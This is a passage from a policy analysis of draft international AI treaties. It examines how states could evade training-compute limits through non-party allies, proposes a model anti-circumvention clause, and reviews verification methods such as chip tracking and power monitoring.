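Article VIII also does not specify what a party must know or intend. Suppose a professor in Sudland teaches an online course on training methods, and a student in Tarnia later uses them in prohibited research. The article does not provide Sudland with the defence that nobody could have foreseen this. The Coalition Technical Body can clarify which research the agreement prohibits, but not how much a teacher has to know about a student's plans.

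### Differences between the two versions

The two versions share the wording of most of these clauses but differ in who applies them and how much research they restrict:

| | Book website | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | A new agency, with a 15-member council that mostly votes by majority | A council of the United States and China, which can add members and decides by consensus |
| Chipmaking equipment sold between parties | The agency assesses the risk | The council must agree |
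| Limit on chip production | None | The council may set one |
| Restricted research | Includes any improvement in the capabilities or efficiency of leading models | Only research that materially advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification |
| Research on narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis | No express exemption in Article VIII | "Permitted and encouraged" |
| Monitoring of researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |

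The change in decision-making probably matters most for evasion. In the later version, inspections of suspected sites need consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, and presumably also a finding that it had evaded the limits. Under the website's version, a majority could overrule either country. The revision makes the agreement easier for the two leading AI powers to accept, but leaves them to police each other, mainly through their own intelligence services.

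### The compute-cap treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a shorter 2023 draft by Andrea Miotti and a colleague, uses the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but counts a different kind of operation. It requires each party to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the limit, for civilian and military purposes.

This wording covers some things that MIRI's does not. A ban on transferring an AI system would naturally include its weights, and a duty to prohibit an activity applies to companies as well as governments. But the ban on possession would have outlawed many models already in use, which MIRI's agreement would allow people to keep running.

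The compute-cap draft restricts help to outsiders much less, and it has no ban on assistance. Parties must report large concentrations of advanced hardware, but they may sell that hardware to anyone. The treaty enters into force after only two ratifications, so it could bind just Norland and Sudland, and Norland could then legally supply Tarnia with 100,000 chips. Under the treaty, Sudland could respond only through negotiation or another peaceful method that both sides accepted.

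### What both drafts leave out

Neither draft has a general anti-circumvention clause. Article V of MIRI's draft does forbid parties to split up or hide chips "to evade" the monitoring requirement, or to rotate small groups of chips among sites "to defeat monitoring". These rules concern chips that a party holds itself, so they would not stop it from working through another state.

Neither draft has a rule on subsidiaries like the American headquarters rule, and neither sets a test of knowledge or intent for those who help. Under Article II of MIRI's agreement, a developer that exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence, so an accuser does not have to prove its purpose. The presumption does not extend to a foreign government that paid for the work.

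Neither text exempts existing cooperation. Under Article VI, a party with a contract to supply AI chips to a non-party ally would need an authorisation that the Coalition Technical Body would normally refuse. This closes a loophole that START I left open, but a government with such a contract would probably insist on an exemption, as the United States did for its missile sales to Britain.

Taken together, the two texts deal with the main routes of evasion as follows:

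| What Norland does | MIRI, November 2025 | Compute-cap draft |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a prohibited training run itself on Tarnia's soil | Banned | Probably banned |
| Pays for Tarnia's own run, using known methods | Open, unless Article I's general words cover it | Open |
| Lets a Norland company's subsidiary in Tarnia do the training | Open if the subsidiary is outside Norland's jurisdiction | Open on the same condition |
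| Supplies AI chips to Tarnia | Presumption of denial | Open |
| Shares new training methods | Banned if the research is prohibited, open if it is controlled | Open |
| Sends the weights of a model above the limit | Not expressly banned | Banned |

### The cost of staying out

MIRI's agreement would deny non-parties access to new AI chips, and might also restrict their access to ordinary electronics. It defines an "advanced" chip as one made with a 28-nanometre process or a newer one. Manufacturers have used 28-nanometre processes since about 2011, so the definition includes the main processors in modern phones. Article VI does not specify whether the restriction applies to a chip inside a finished product. If it does, non-parties would need the coalition's permission to import products such as phones.

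In its post on non-parties, MIRI treats much of this pressure as deliberate. It also recommends banning imports of AI services from non-parties, but wants to balance the penalties with benefits such as access to the coalition's computing clusters, technical assistance and help with costs. Under the later version of the agreement, only members of the Executive Council fund the regular budget, which spares smaller parties that expense. But no article obliges the coalition to share its computing power. The NPT contains a stronger promise to countries without nuclear weapons on peaceful nuclear technology. Without a similar promise, a small state would have to trust the coalition to provide the benefits.

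### The ban on teaching and publishing

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They defend it by pointing out that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level at which the agreement requires any monitoring. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in about three days. This is a strong argument that a limit on training would not last long by itself, but it does not show that the ban has to include teaching, since a narrower rule could restrict new results and exempt established knowledge.

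The ban could also slow AI safety research, because safety researchers often use the same training methods as everyone else. The agreement allows exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, but Article VIII has no general exemption for safety research.

In the United States, a ban on publishing would also raise a constitutional problem. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the "born secret" rule violated the right to free speech. A treaty can't override the Constitution, so Congress might be unable to implement all of Article VIII.

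Enforcement would be difficult too. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), an August 2025 talk on an earlier version of the draft, called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. The plan proposes interviews with researchers, auditors in high-risk organisations and protection for whistleblowers. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a small group working on a new approach might need only ordinary computers.

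### Force against states that never agreed

Article XII allows a party to take "Protective Actions" against anyone, including a non-party, if there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. These actions can include cyberattacks, military strikes and seizing chips. Except in emergencies, a party must first try measures such as sanctions. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and the Executive Council reviews it.

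Tarnia has not agreed to the treaty, and a treaty can't remove a non-party's rights. The UN Charter generally forbids the use of force. Article XII of the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter, but Article 51 refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Many governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but training a model in a data centre is not obviously an attack of any kind. The parties can promise not to retaliate against each other for a strike on Tarnia, as the draft requires, but they can't make the strike lawful against Tarnia.

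Scher and colleagues reply that states already act this way when they feel threatened, and that written conditions would make the threat more credible and harder to abuse. Their examples include the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. These cases are evidence that states would act, but not that they would have a right to. Authorisation by the UN Security Council would provide a firmer legal basis, although any permanent member could veto it.

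### Whether the United States and China would accept

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the institute's plan to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers' alliance with the Soviet Union against Germany. The comparison assumes that at least one of the two governments is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that the other takes the possibility seriously. But Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union when that alliance formed, whereas the danger from superintelligence is still a prediction that many people dispute. MIRI admits that one could reasonably object that the threat is not clear.

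MIRI does not expect the two governments to accept the whole agreement at once. In its May 2026 summary, it proposes that they start by jointly promising not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs. They would negotiate binding limits only after these steps, while jointly testing methods of verification.

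Article VI would still be difficult for both the United States and China. The United States would give up its lead in AI, as its drafters concede, and China would gain a veto over American purchases of chipmaking equipment. China would have to accept the same veto over its own purchases, which would probably hurt it more because it depends heavily on foreign machines. Chip sales between parties would be presumed approved, but approval by the Coalition Technical Body would only permit a sale. The agreement would not oblige the United States to allow the sale or to end its export controls, so China would probably demand a separate commitment on chips before it signed.

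## Drafting a clause for an AI treaty

The draft AI treaties leave several routes through Tarnia open. The article below is meant to close them for a simpler treaty, in which Norland and Sudland ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and Tarnia, Norland's ally, stays out. That ceiling is moderate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, and the ceiling ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ in the four that have one.

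The text is only an illustration. No government has proposed it, and its figures are guesses. A "prohibited run" is one above the ceiling, and a "prohibited model" is any model produced by such a run, regardless of who carried it out or when.

1. No Party shall evade this Treaty through another state, a company or any other person, or in any other manner. A prohibited run counts as a Party's own if the Party directs it or obtains the resulting model weights. The paragraphs below do not narrow this one.
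2. No Party shall transfer the chipmaking tools in Annex A to a non-party. No Party shall transfer the AI chips and chip parts in Annex A to a non-party, or rent it more than 1,000 H100-equivalents in total, unless the non-party has accepted in writing the ban on prohibited runs and the monitoring of all its computing clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents.
3. No Party shall assist, encourage or induce anyone to carry out a prohibited run if it knows, or would know after reasonable enquiry, that its conduct is likely to contribute to one.
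4. No Party shall transfer or publish the weights of a prohibited model, or unpublished instructions specially worked out for prohibited runs or for avoiding monitoring. Teaching, safety research and warnings of danger remain free if they do not include such weights or instructions.
5. Each Party shall prohibit by law, and take all reasonable steps to prevent, the same acts by anyone on its territory, by its nationals abroad, and by any company that it or they control. Combined ownership of 50 per cent or more counts as control.
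6. A Party may take part in military operations with a non-party that uses a prohibited model. It shall not operate the model, ask for its use, help to improve it or train other models on its answers.
7. Annex B lists all existing cooperation that this Article exempts, with the recipient, the items, a maximum quantity and an end date. Additions require the consent of every Party. A Party shall notify the others 14 days before each exempt delivery.
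8. A Party shall answer a complaint under this Article within five days. If the answer does not settle the matter, a panel of five from a standing list shall rule within 21 days of the complaint. The ruling binds the Parties unless all of them reject it. A disputed delivery stops until the panel rules or the 21 days end.

### A general clause, a list or both

A list is easier to obey, but it covers only what its drafters thought of. The first American chip controls, for example, did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries.

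A general clause covers new methods but invites arguments like those over SALT II's Article XII, which set no test of circumvention. The draft therefore sets two tests: whether Norland directs the run, and whether it ends up with the weights. Both would be difficult to prove without an informant, but the parties would at least be arguing about facts rather than about what counts as circumvention.

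If the treaty includes both kinds of clause, Norland's lawyers could argue that anything missing from the list must be lawful, much as the United States argued that SALT II's general clause did not cover transfers. The last sentence of the first paragraph is meant to prevent that argument. Norland might reasonably object that it is signing a promise with no clear limits, and it would have to trust the panel to apply it sensibly.

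### How far down the supply chain "component" reaches

An AI chip comes from a long chain of suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only a few companies control the important stages: TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Spare parts and software keys for those machines come further down the chain, followed by power supplies, cooling plants and network cables.

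Annex A should cover each item in the supply chain that has few makers and few uses outside advanced chips. This would include processors, memory, packaging equipment and lithography machines, along with parts and software keys specially designed for the machines. It would leave out cooling plants, which every large data centre needs, because hospitals and hotels buy similar equipment. A longer list would give Sudland more chances to stop Tarnia, but it would also require licences for a great deal of trade unrelated to AI. If Norland knows that a cooling plant is for a prohibited run, the ban on assistance still applies.

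Listed chips should count by their performance, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* used a similar rule for missile launchers. Once a party had developed and tested a launcher for intercontinental missiles, every launcher of that type counted as an intercontinental missile launcher.

The list will also go out of date. Agreed Statement D to the ABM Treaty, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, left specific limits on future technologies to later discussion and agreement. This is too slow for chips, and it lets a party that likes the new technology hold up the limits. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the head of the technical body can make urgent changes to some other limits immediately, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. The same procedure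 would suit Annex A.

### The substitution problem in numbers

The condition on chip sales in the second paragraph is unusually demanding, because it covers chips that Norland never supplied. Some arithmetic shows why.

Tarnia has 60,000 H100-equivalents and needs 40,000 of them for permitted work, such as running existing models for its businesses. Each can perform 990 trillion operations a second, the figure in Scher and colleagues' definition. Assume that a real training run achieves 40 per cent of that. The length of a prohibited run is then:

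days = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400)

The last figure is the number of seconds in a day. With its 20,000 spare chips, Tarnia would need about 146 days.

Now Norland sells Tarnia another 40,000 chips on condition that they do only permitted work, and inspectors confirm that they do. But Tarnia has moved all its permitted work onto the imported chips, so its own 60,000 are free to finish the prohibited run in about 49 days. The imported chips have shortened the run by two thirds without being used for it.

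| Norland supplies | Condition | Chips free for a prohibited run | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 20,000 | 146 |
| 10,000 | Inspectors monitor the imported chips | 30,000 | 97 |
| 40,000 | Inspectors monitor the imported chips | 60,000 | 49 |
| 40,000 | Tarnia also scraps 40,000 of its own | 20,000 | 146 |
| 40,000 | Inspectors monitor all of Tarnia's large clusters | Only chips that Tarnia has hidden | 292 if it has hidden 10,000 |

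These figures assume that all the free chips can work together on one run. They would roughly halve if Tarnia trained at lower numerical precision, because an H100 then performs about twice as many operations a second, but their proportions would stay the same.

Uranium sales to India raised the same problem. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called them "indirect assistance" to India's bomb programme, according to Rediff. The NPT's parties had already said that new nuclear supplies to a non-nuclear-weapon state should require, "as a necessary precondition", safeguards on all its nuclear material and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons (United Nations, 1995). The draft applies the same condition to chips. Exporting countries later exempted India from their version of the nuclear rule, so the draft does not let suppliers waive the condition for chips.

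A threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents is low enough for this treaty, because a cluster of that size would need eight years to complete a prohibited run. Sites that share work over a network should count as one cluster. The condition also has to cover rented computing. If Tarnia rented 40,000 chips in Norland for its permitted work, it would free as many chips at home as if it had bought them.

Scrapping old chips would be a less intrusive alternative. Inspectors would only have to count the chips as Tarnia destroyed them, and Tarnia would be no closer to a prohibited run than before the sale. But Tarnia would still have 20,000 unmonitored chips to spare, so scrapping is a fallback if Tarnia refuses wider inspections.

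Ashley Tellis, who defended the US-India deal, argued that the substitution argument, taken to its logical conclusion, would forbid parties to have "any economic intercourse" with India, since all trade frees some resources that could go to weapons (reported in Dutto 2006). His logic is correct, so a treaty has to draw the line somewhere. An agreed statement should confirm that freeing a non-party's resources matters only for Annex A items and rented computing. Norland could then sell Tarnia wheat, electricity or chatbot subscriptions. The chatbot would free a few chips in Tarnia, but banning ordinary online services would be out of proportion to the risk.

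Full monitoring has one serious weakness, which is that Tarnia could accept it, take delivery of 100,000 chips, then expel the inspectors and finish a prohibited run in about 29 days. Norland should therefore deliver in instalments, so that Tarnia always has further deliveries to lose.

### Knowledge, reason to know or intent

An intent requirement would make the ban on assistance almost useless, since Norland could always reply that it meant to help an ally, not a training run. Requiring actual knowledge is better, but it rewards a ministry for not asking questions. A "reason to know" standard would cover that ministry, but it worries honest suppliers, who may not be sure how much they have to find out.

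Under the draft, Norland commits a breach if it transfers a listed chip, a listed tool or the weights of a prohibited model, regardless of what it knew. This rule is strict because these items are dangerous and Norland can easily identify them. Any other help is a breach only if Sudland shows that Norland knew, or would have known after reasonable enquiry, that the help was likely to contribute to a prohibited run.

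How much checking is reasonable depends on the kind of help given. A company that sells Tarnia a cooling plant for a 100-megawatt building should ask what the building is for, but a lecturer need not investigate each student who takes a course on machine learning. An agreed statement could list the checks expected in the most common cases and establish a presumption that a supplier who made them had no reason to know. Some governments would still resist this test, and the International Law Commission did not adopt similar wording for its general rule. But they have less reason to object here, because the test would cover only one activity and bind only states that had accepted it.

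### Companies and subsidiaries

Because most of the people who could help Tarnia are not officials, the draft requires Norland to make the same acts illegal for its residents, its citizens abroad and the foreign companies they control. Norland breaches the treaty if it has no suitable law or fails to take reasonable steps to enforce it, but not merely because one of its companies cheats.

The 50 per cent rule adds owners' stakes together, as the suspended American rule on listed companies does. A company in which those stakes total only 49 per cent can still be covered, because control can also come from contracts or from the right to appoint directors.

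Tarnia can fairly object to a rule that covers subsidiaries, because a subsidiary in its territory is subject to its law. Tarnia might order the subsidiary to continue work that Norland has told it to stop. Norland could still penalise the parent company, and would probably meet its obligation by making the parent either sell the subsidiary or stop supplying it with money, staff and chips. Without the rule, however, a Norland company could continue its training by moving it across the border.

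### Weights, training methods and publication

Publishing a model's weights gives them to everyone, including Tarnia, and nobody can recall the copies. The draft therefore treats publication as a transfer. This rule covers only prohibited models, including those that Norland's laboratories trained before the treaty, so companies could still release models below the ceiling. It would burden outside researchers and small companies that depend on published models, and the burden would grow if the parties later lowered the ceiling.

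Tarnia could also take a published model just below the ceiling and train it further. The treaty should count the original training towards the total, so that Norland could not justify helping with the further training by calling it a small run. Scher and colleagues address this with a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of models that predate their agreement.

Training methods are harder. Suppose that Norland's researchers discover how to reach the same capability with a third of the computing. If they tell Tarnia, it can finish the training run on its 20,000 spare chips in 49 days instead of 146, the same time it would have saved by adding 40,000 chips. The run would also take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the ceiling, so it would no longer be prohibited.

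This is a good reason to restrict methods broadly, as Scher and colleagues do. But a broad ban would cover much of ordinary computer science, and a ceiling the parties never lowered would become obsolete even if nobody shared anything with Tarnia. The draft borrows "specially worked out" from Agreed Statement G, which would cover an unpublished manual for coordinating 60,000 chips in a prohibited run, but not a paper on a more efficient algorithm. The parties would have to respond to better algorithms by lowering the ceiling, which would affect Tarnia only if it had accepted the ban in return for chips.

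### Using an ally's prohibited model

If Tarnia trains a prohibited model without help, Norland's soldiers may end up working in a joint headquarters that relies on it. A complete ban on working with Tarnia's forces would be simple, but it could end the alliance or keep Norland out of the treaty. Allowing Norland unlimited use of the model would let it benefit from something it had promised not to build, and would give it a reason to hope Tarnia builds one.

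The draft allows the joint operation but bars Norland from operating the model or asking Tarnia to use it. It bans all such requests, which makes it stricter than Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention. Norland's soldiers could act on a warning of an incoming missile from Tarnia's model, but could not send the model questions. The ban on training other models with the model's answers is meant to prevent distillation.

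This line would be awkward in practice. An officer who asks a Tarnian colleague for "your best estimate" may know that the colleague will use the model to produce it. Military orders would have to treat such a question as a request to use the model.

### Closed and notified exemptions

Norland may have contracts with Tarnia that it will not give up. If the treaty lists them as exemptions, Norland can sign and Sudland knows what they are, but Norland keeps an advantage that Sudland cannot match. START I's exemption for Britain involved the same tradeoff.

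Annex B would contain entries such as "Tarnia, 5,000 H100-equivalents, until 31 December 2029" instead of START I's vague "patterns of cooperation". The quantity limits the advantage and the end date makes it temporary. A successor treaty should copy the old entries unchanged rather than updating them, as New START did.

An exempt delivery still frees Tarnia's own chips for a prohibited run. The 5,000 chips in this example would shorten that run from 146 days to 117, and Sudland should calculate this effect before it agrees to the entry.

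### Who rules on a dispute, and how fast

SALT II's commission could not rule on a complaint, and the parties gave it information only "on a voluntary basis". Years of inconclusive talks were tolerable in a dispute over submarines that took years to build, but they would be too slow to stop an AI training run that takes 49 days.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a government ten days to answer a request for clarification. Scher and colleagues shorten this to five, with an acknowledgement within 36 hours, but then send the dispute to a council on which the United States and China each have a veto. The draft clause gives the accused party no veto. Each side would choose two members of the panel from the standing list, and those four would choose the fifth. If Sudland complained on the first day of the run, the panel would rule after 21 days, with 28 days of the run left. Sudland would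 probably notice later, so the disputed delivery stops as soon as it complains.

The panel would decide only whether Norland had broken its own promises. It would not have to judge Tarnia, so Tarnia's absence from the proceedings would not block the case, as it might at the International Court of Justice.

Powerful states rarely accept binding rulings on their security. There is some encouragement in the World Trade Organization, whose members agreed to adopt panel rulings unless every member objects. But its appeals body stopped functioning in 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments, so Norland and Sudland should fill the standing list before the treaty enters into force. If they refuse binding rulings, the panel could still publish findings of fact, and the automatic halt to deliveries would be worth having anyway.

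Sudland could abuse the halt by complaining about every shipment to damage Norland's trade. The time limit reduces the harm, and the panel should be able to reject immediately any complaint that lacks evidence.

### Testing the draft against older clauses

The table applies the draft and four older clauses to six situations. A prohibited model replaces the banned weapon, an AI chip replaces the weapon's component, and Norland has the duties of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. The company, the engineers and the laboratory are private. Norland's government approves both sales. Tarnia says the sales are for permitted work and has not accepted monitoring.

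| Situation | SALT II, Article XII | ABM Treaty, Article IX and Statement G | NPT, Article I | Cluster munitions convention, Articles 1 and 21 | Draft article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland's company carries out a prohibited run in Tarnia | Open unless the government is behind it | Open unless the government is behind it | Open | Open unless the government helps | Banned |
| Norland sells Tarnia AI chips | Disputed | Banned | Disputed | Disputed | Banned until Tarnia accepts full monitoring |
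| Norland sells Tarnia chipmaking tools | Disputed | Open, since a tool is not a component | Disputed | Disputed | Banned |
| Norland's engineers work on Tarnia's prohibited run | Open unless the government sent them | Open, except for special blueprints from the government | Banned if the government sent them | Banned if the government sent them | Banned |
| Norland's laboratory publishes the weights of a prohibited model | Open unless the government is behind it | Open unless the government is behind it | Open unless the government is behind it | Probably open, since Norland keeps its own copy | Banned |
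| Norland uses Tarnia's prohibited model in a joint operation | Disputed | Open, since it bans giving and not receiving | Probably open | Banned if Norland operates the model, open if Tarnia does | Banned if Norland operates it or asks for its use |

The older clauses are weakest where a private person acts, because they bind only governments. This slightly understates the reach of the NPT and the cluster munitions convention, which cover some exports and private conduct in other articles. The ABM Treaty's clause is the clearest on chips but doesn't help with the machines that make them.

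The draft clause should pass these test cases because it was written with them in mind, but harder cases would give it trouble. It does not cover an engineer who moved to Tarnia years ago and gave up Norland citizenship, or a company in which Norland investors hold 40 per cent but have no say in its decisions. Tarnia could also buy chips from a fourth country that never joined the treaty, without either Norland or Sudland breaching it.

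### Whether allies would join

Norland might decide that the draft is too burdensome. Its chip companies would lose sales in Tarnia, its soldiers would need new orders, and its government would have to police companies abroad. It could stay out of the treaty, as NATO's members did with the nuclear ban treaty.

The draft requires less than the nuclear ban treaty did. Norland can keep the alliance and its listed contracts, and Tarnia can keep buying chips if it lets inspectors in. These concessions should be enough for an ally that mainly wants AI for its hospitals and businesses. They would not satisfy Tarnia if it wants a prohibited model of its own, or Norland if it privately hopes Tarnia will build one.

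If Norland still refuses, Sudland could give up the restriction on unpublished instructions first, because it is the hardest to enforce. Sudland should keep the condition on chips for as long as possible. Without that condition, Norland could cut Tarnia's run from 146 days to 49 and still comply with the treaty.

### Whether it would harm safety research

Safety researchers sometimes need the weights of the powerful models they study, and they work with colleagues in many countries. Under the draft they could publish tests, describe dangerous behaviour and warn anyone about it, but they could not send the weights of a prohibited model to a colleague in Tarnia. That would be a loss, because outsiders sometimes find faults that a model's developer has missed.

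A general exemption for safety research would be too easy to exploit. The Dutch dispute over the bird flu paper showed how hard it is to classify an experiment by its purpose, and a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. Letting foreign researchers test a model remotely would be safer than sending them its weights. A Tarnian scientist could run tests on a monitored cluster in Norland and receive the results, while the weights stayed in Norland. The scientist would need Norland's permission, so the treaty's technical body should be able to grant access if Norland refuses without a good reason.

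### Whether anyone could verify it

Recent research suggests that inspectors could check some parts of the draft much better than others, and that deliveries are the most promising. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could track new chips from the factory to a monitored site because so few companies make them, and could still do so if the parties lowered the ceiling. They assume that governments would cooperate fully and do not examine legal or commercial obstacles.

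Inspectors would also have to tell whether Tarnia's declared clusters were secretly training. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A program that flagged anything different from the recording detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

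The test used one chip and a small model, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector. At the same error rate, 40,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 4,500 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should produce. Kimpson also found that an operator can defeat the method by slipping a little training into the original recording. The detector can then miss later training and give no sign that anything is wrong. Tarnia's inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips were doing during that recording.

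Weights leaving a declared site would be harder to catch. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes detecting them with devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The devices would give inspectors a short digital fingerprint of all traffic without revealing its content. Inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random and require the operator to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of revealing it. Nobody has built the full device, and it would not help with a site that inspectors do not know about.

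Hidden sites are the weakest point. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them, but they can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000. A prohibited run would take 292 days at the bottom of that range and 29 days at the top. Their detection estimate rests mainly on one public study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

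*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical methods and finds that those a treaty most needs are the least developed. Meters built into chips, for example, might take up to four years to develop and another four to become common. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but they do not cover privately owned clusters. Ansari suggests aiming for tamper-evident equipment, like that used in nuclear inspections, instead of waiting for tamper-proof equipment.

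None of these methods would reveal an engineer's advice to a friend in Tarnia. Detecting such help would depend on informants, intercepted messages and luck, as it does under the NPT's ban on assistance. The ban would still be useful, because if the advice came to light, Norland would have to stop it and could not claim that the treaty allowed it.
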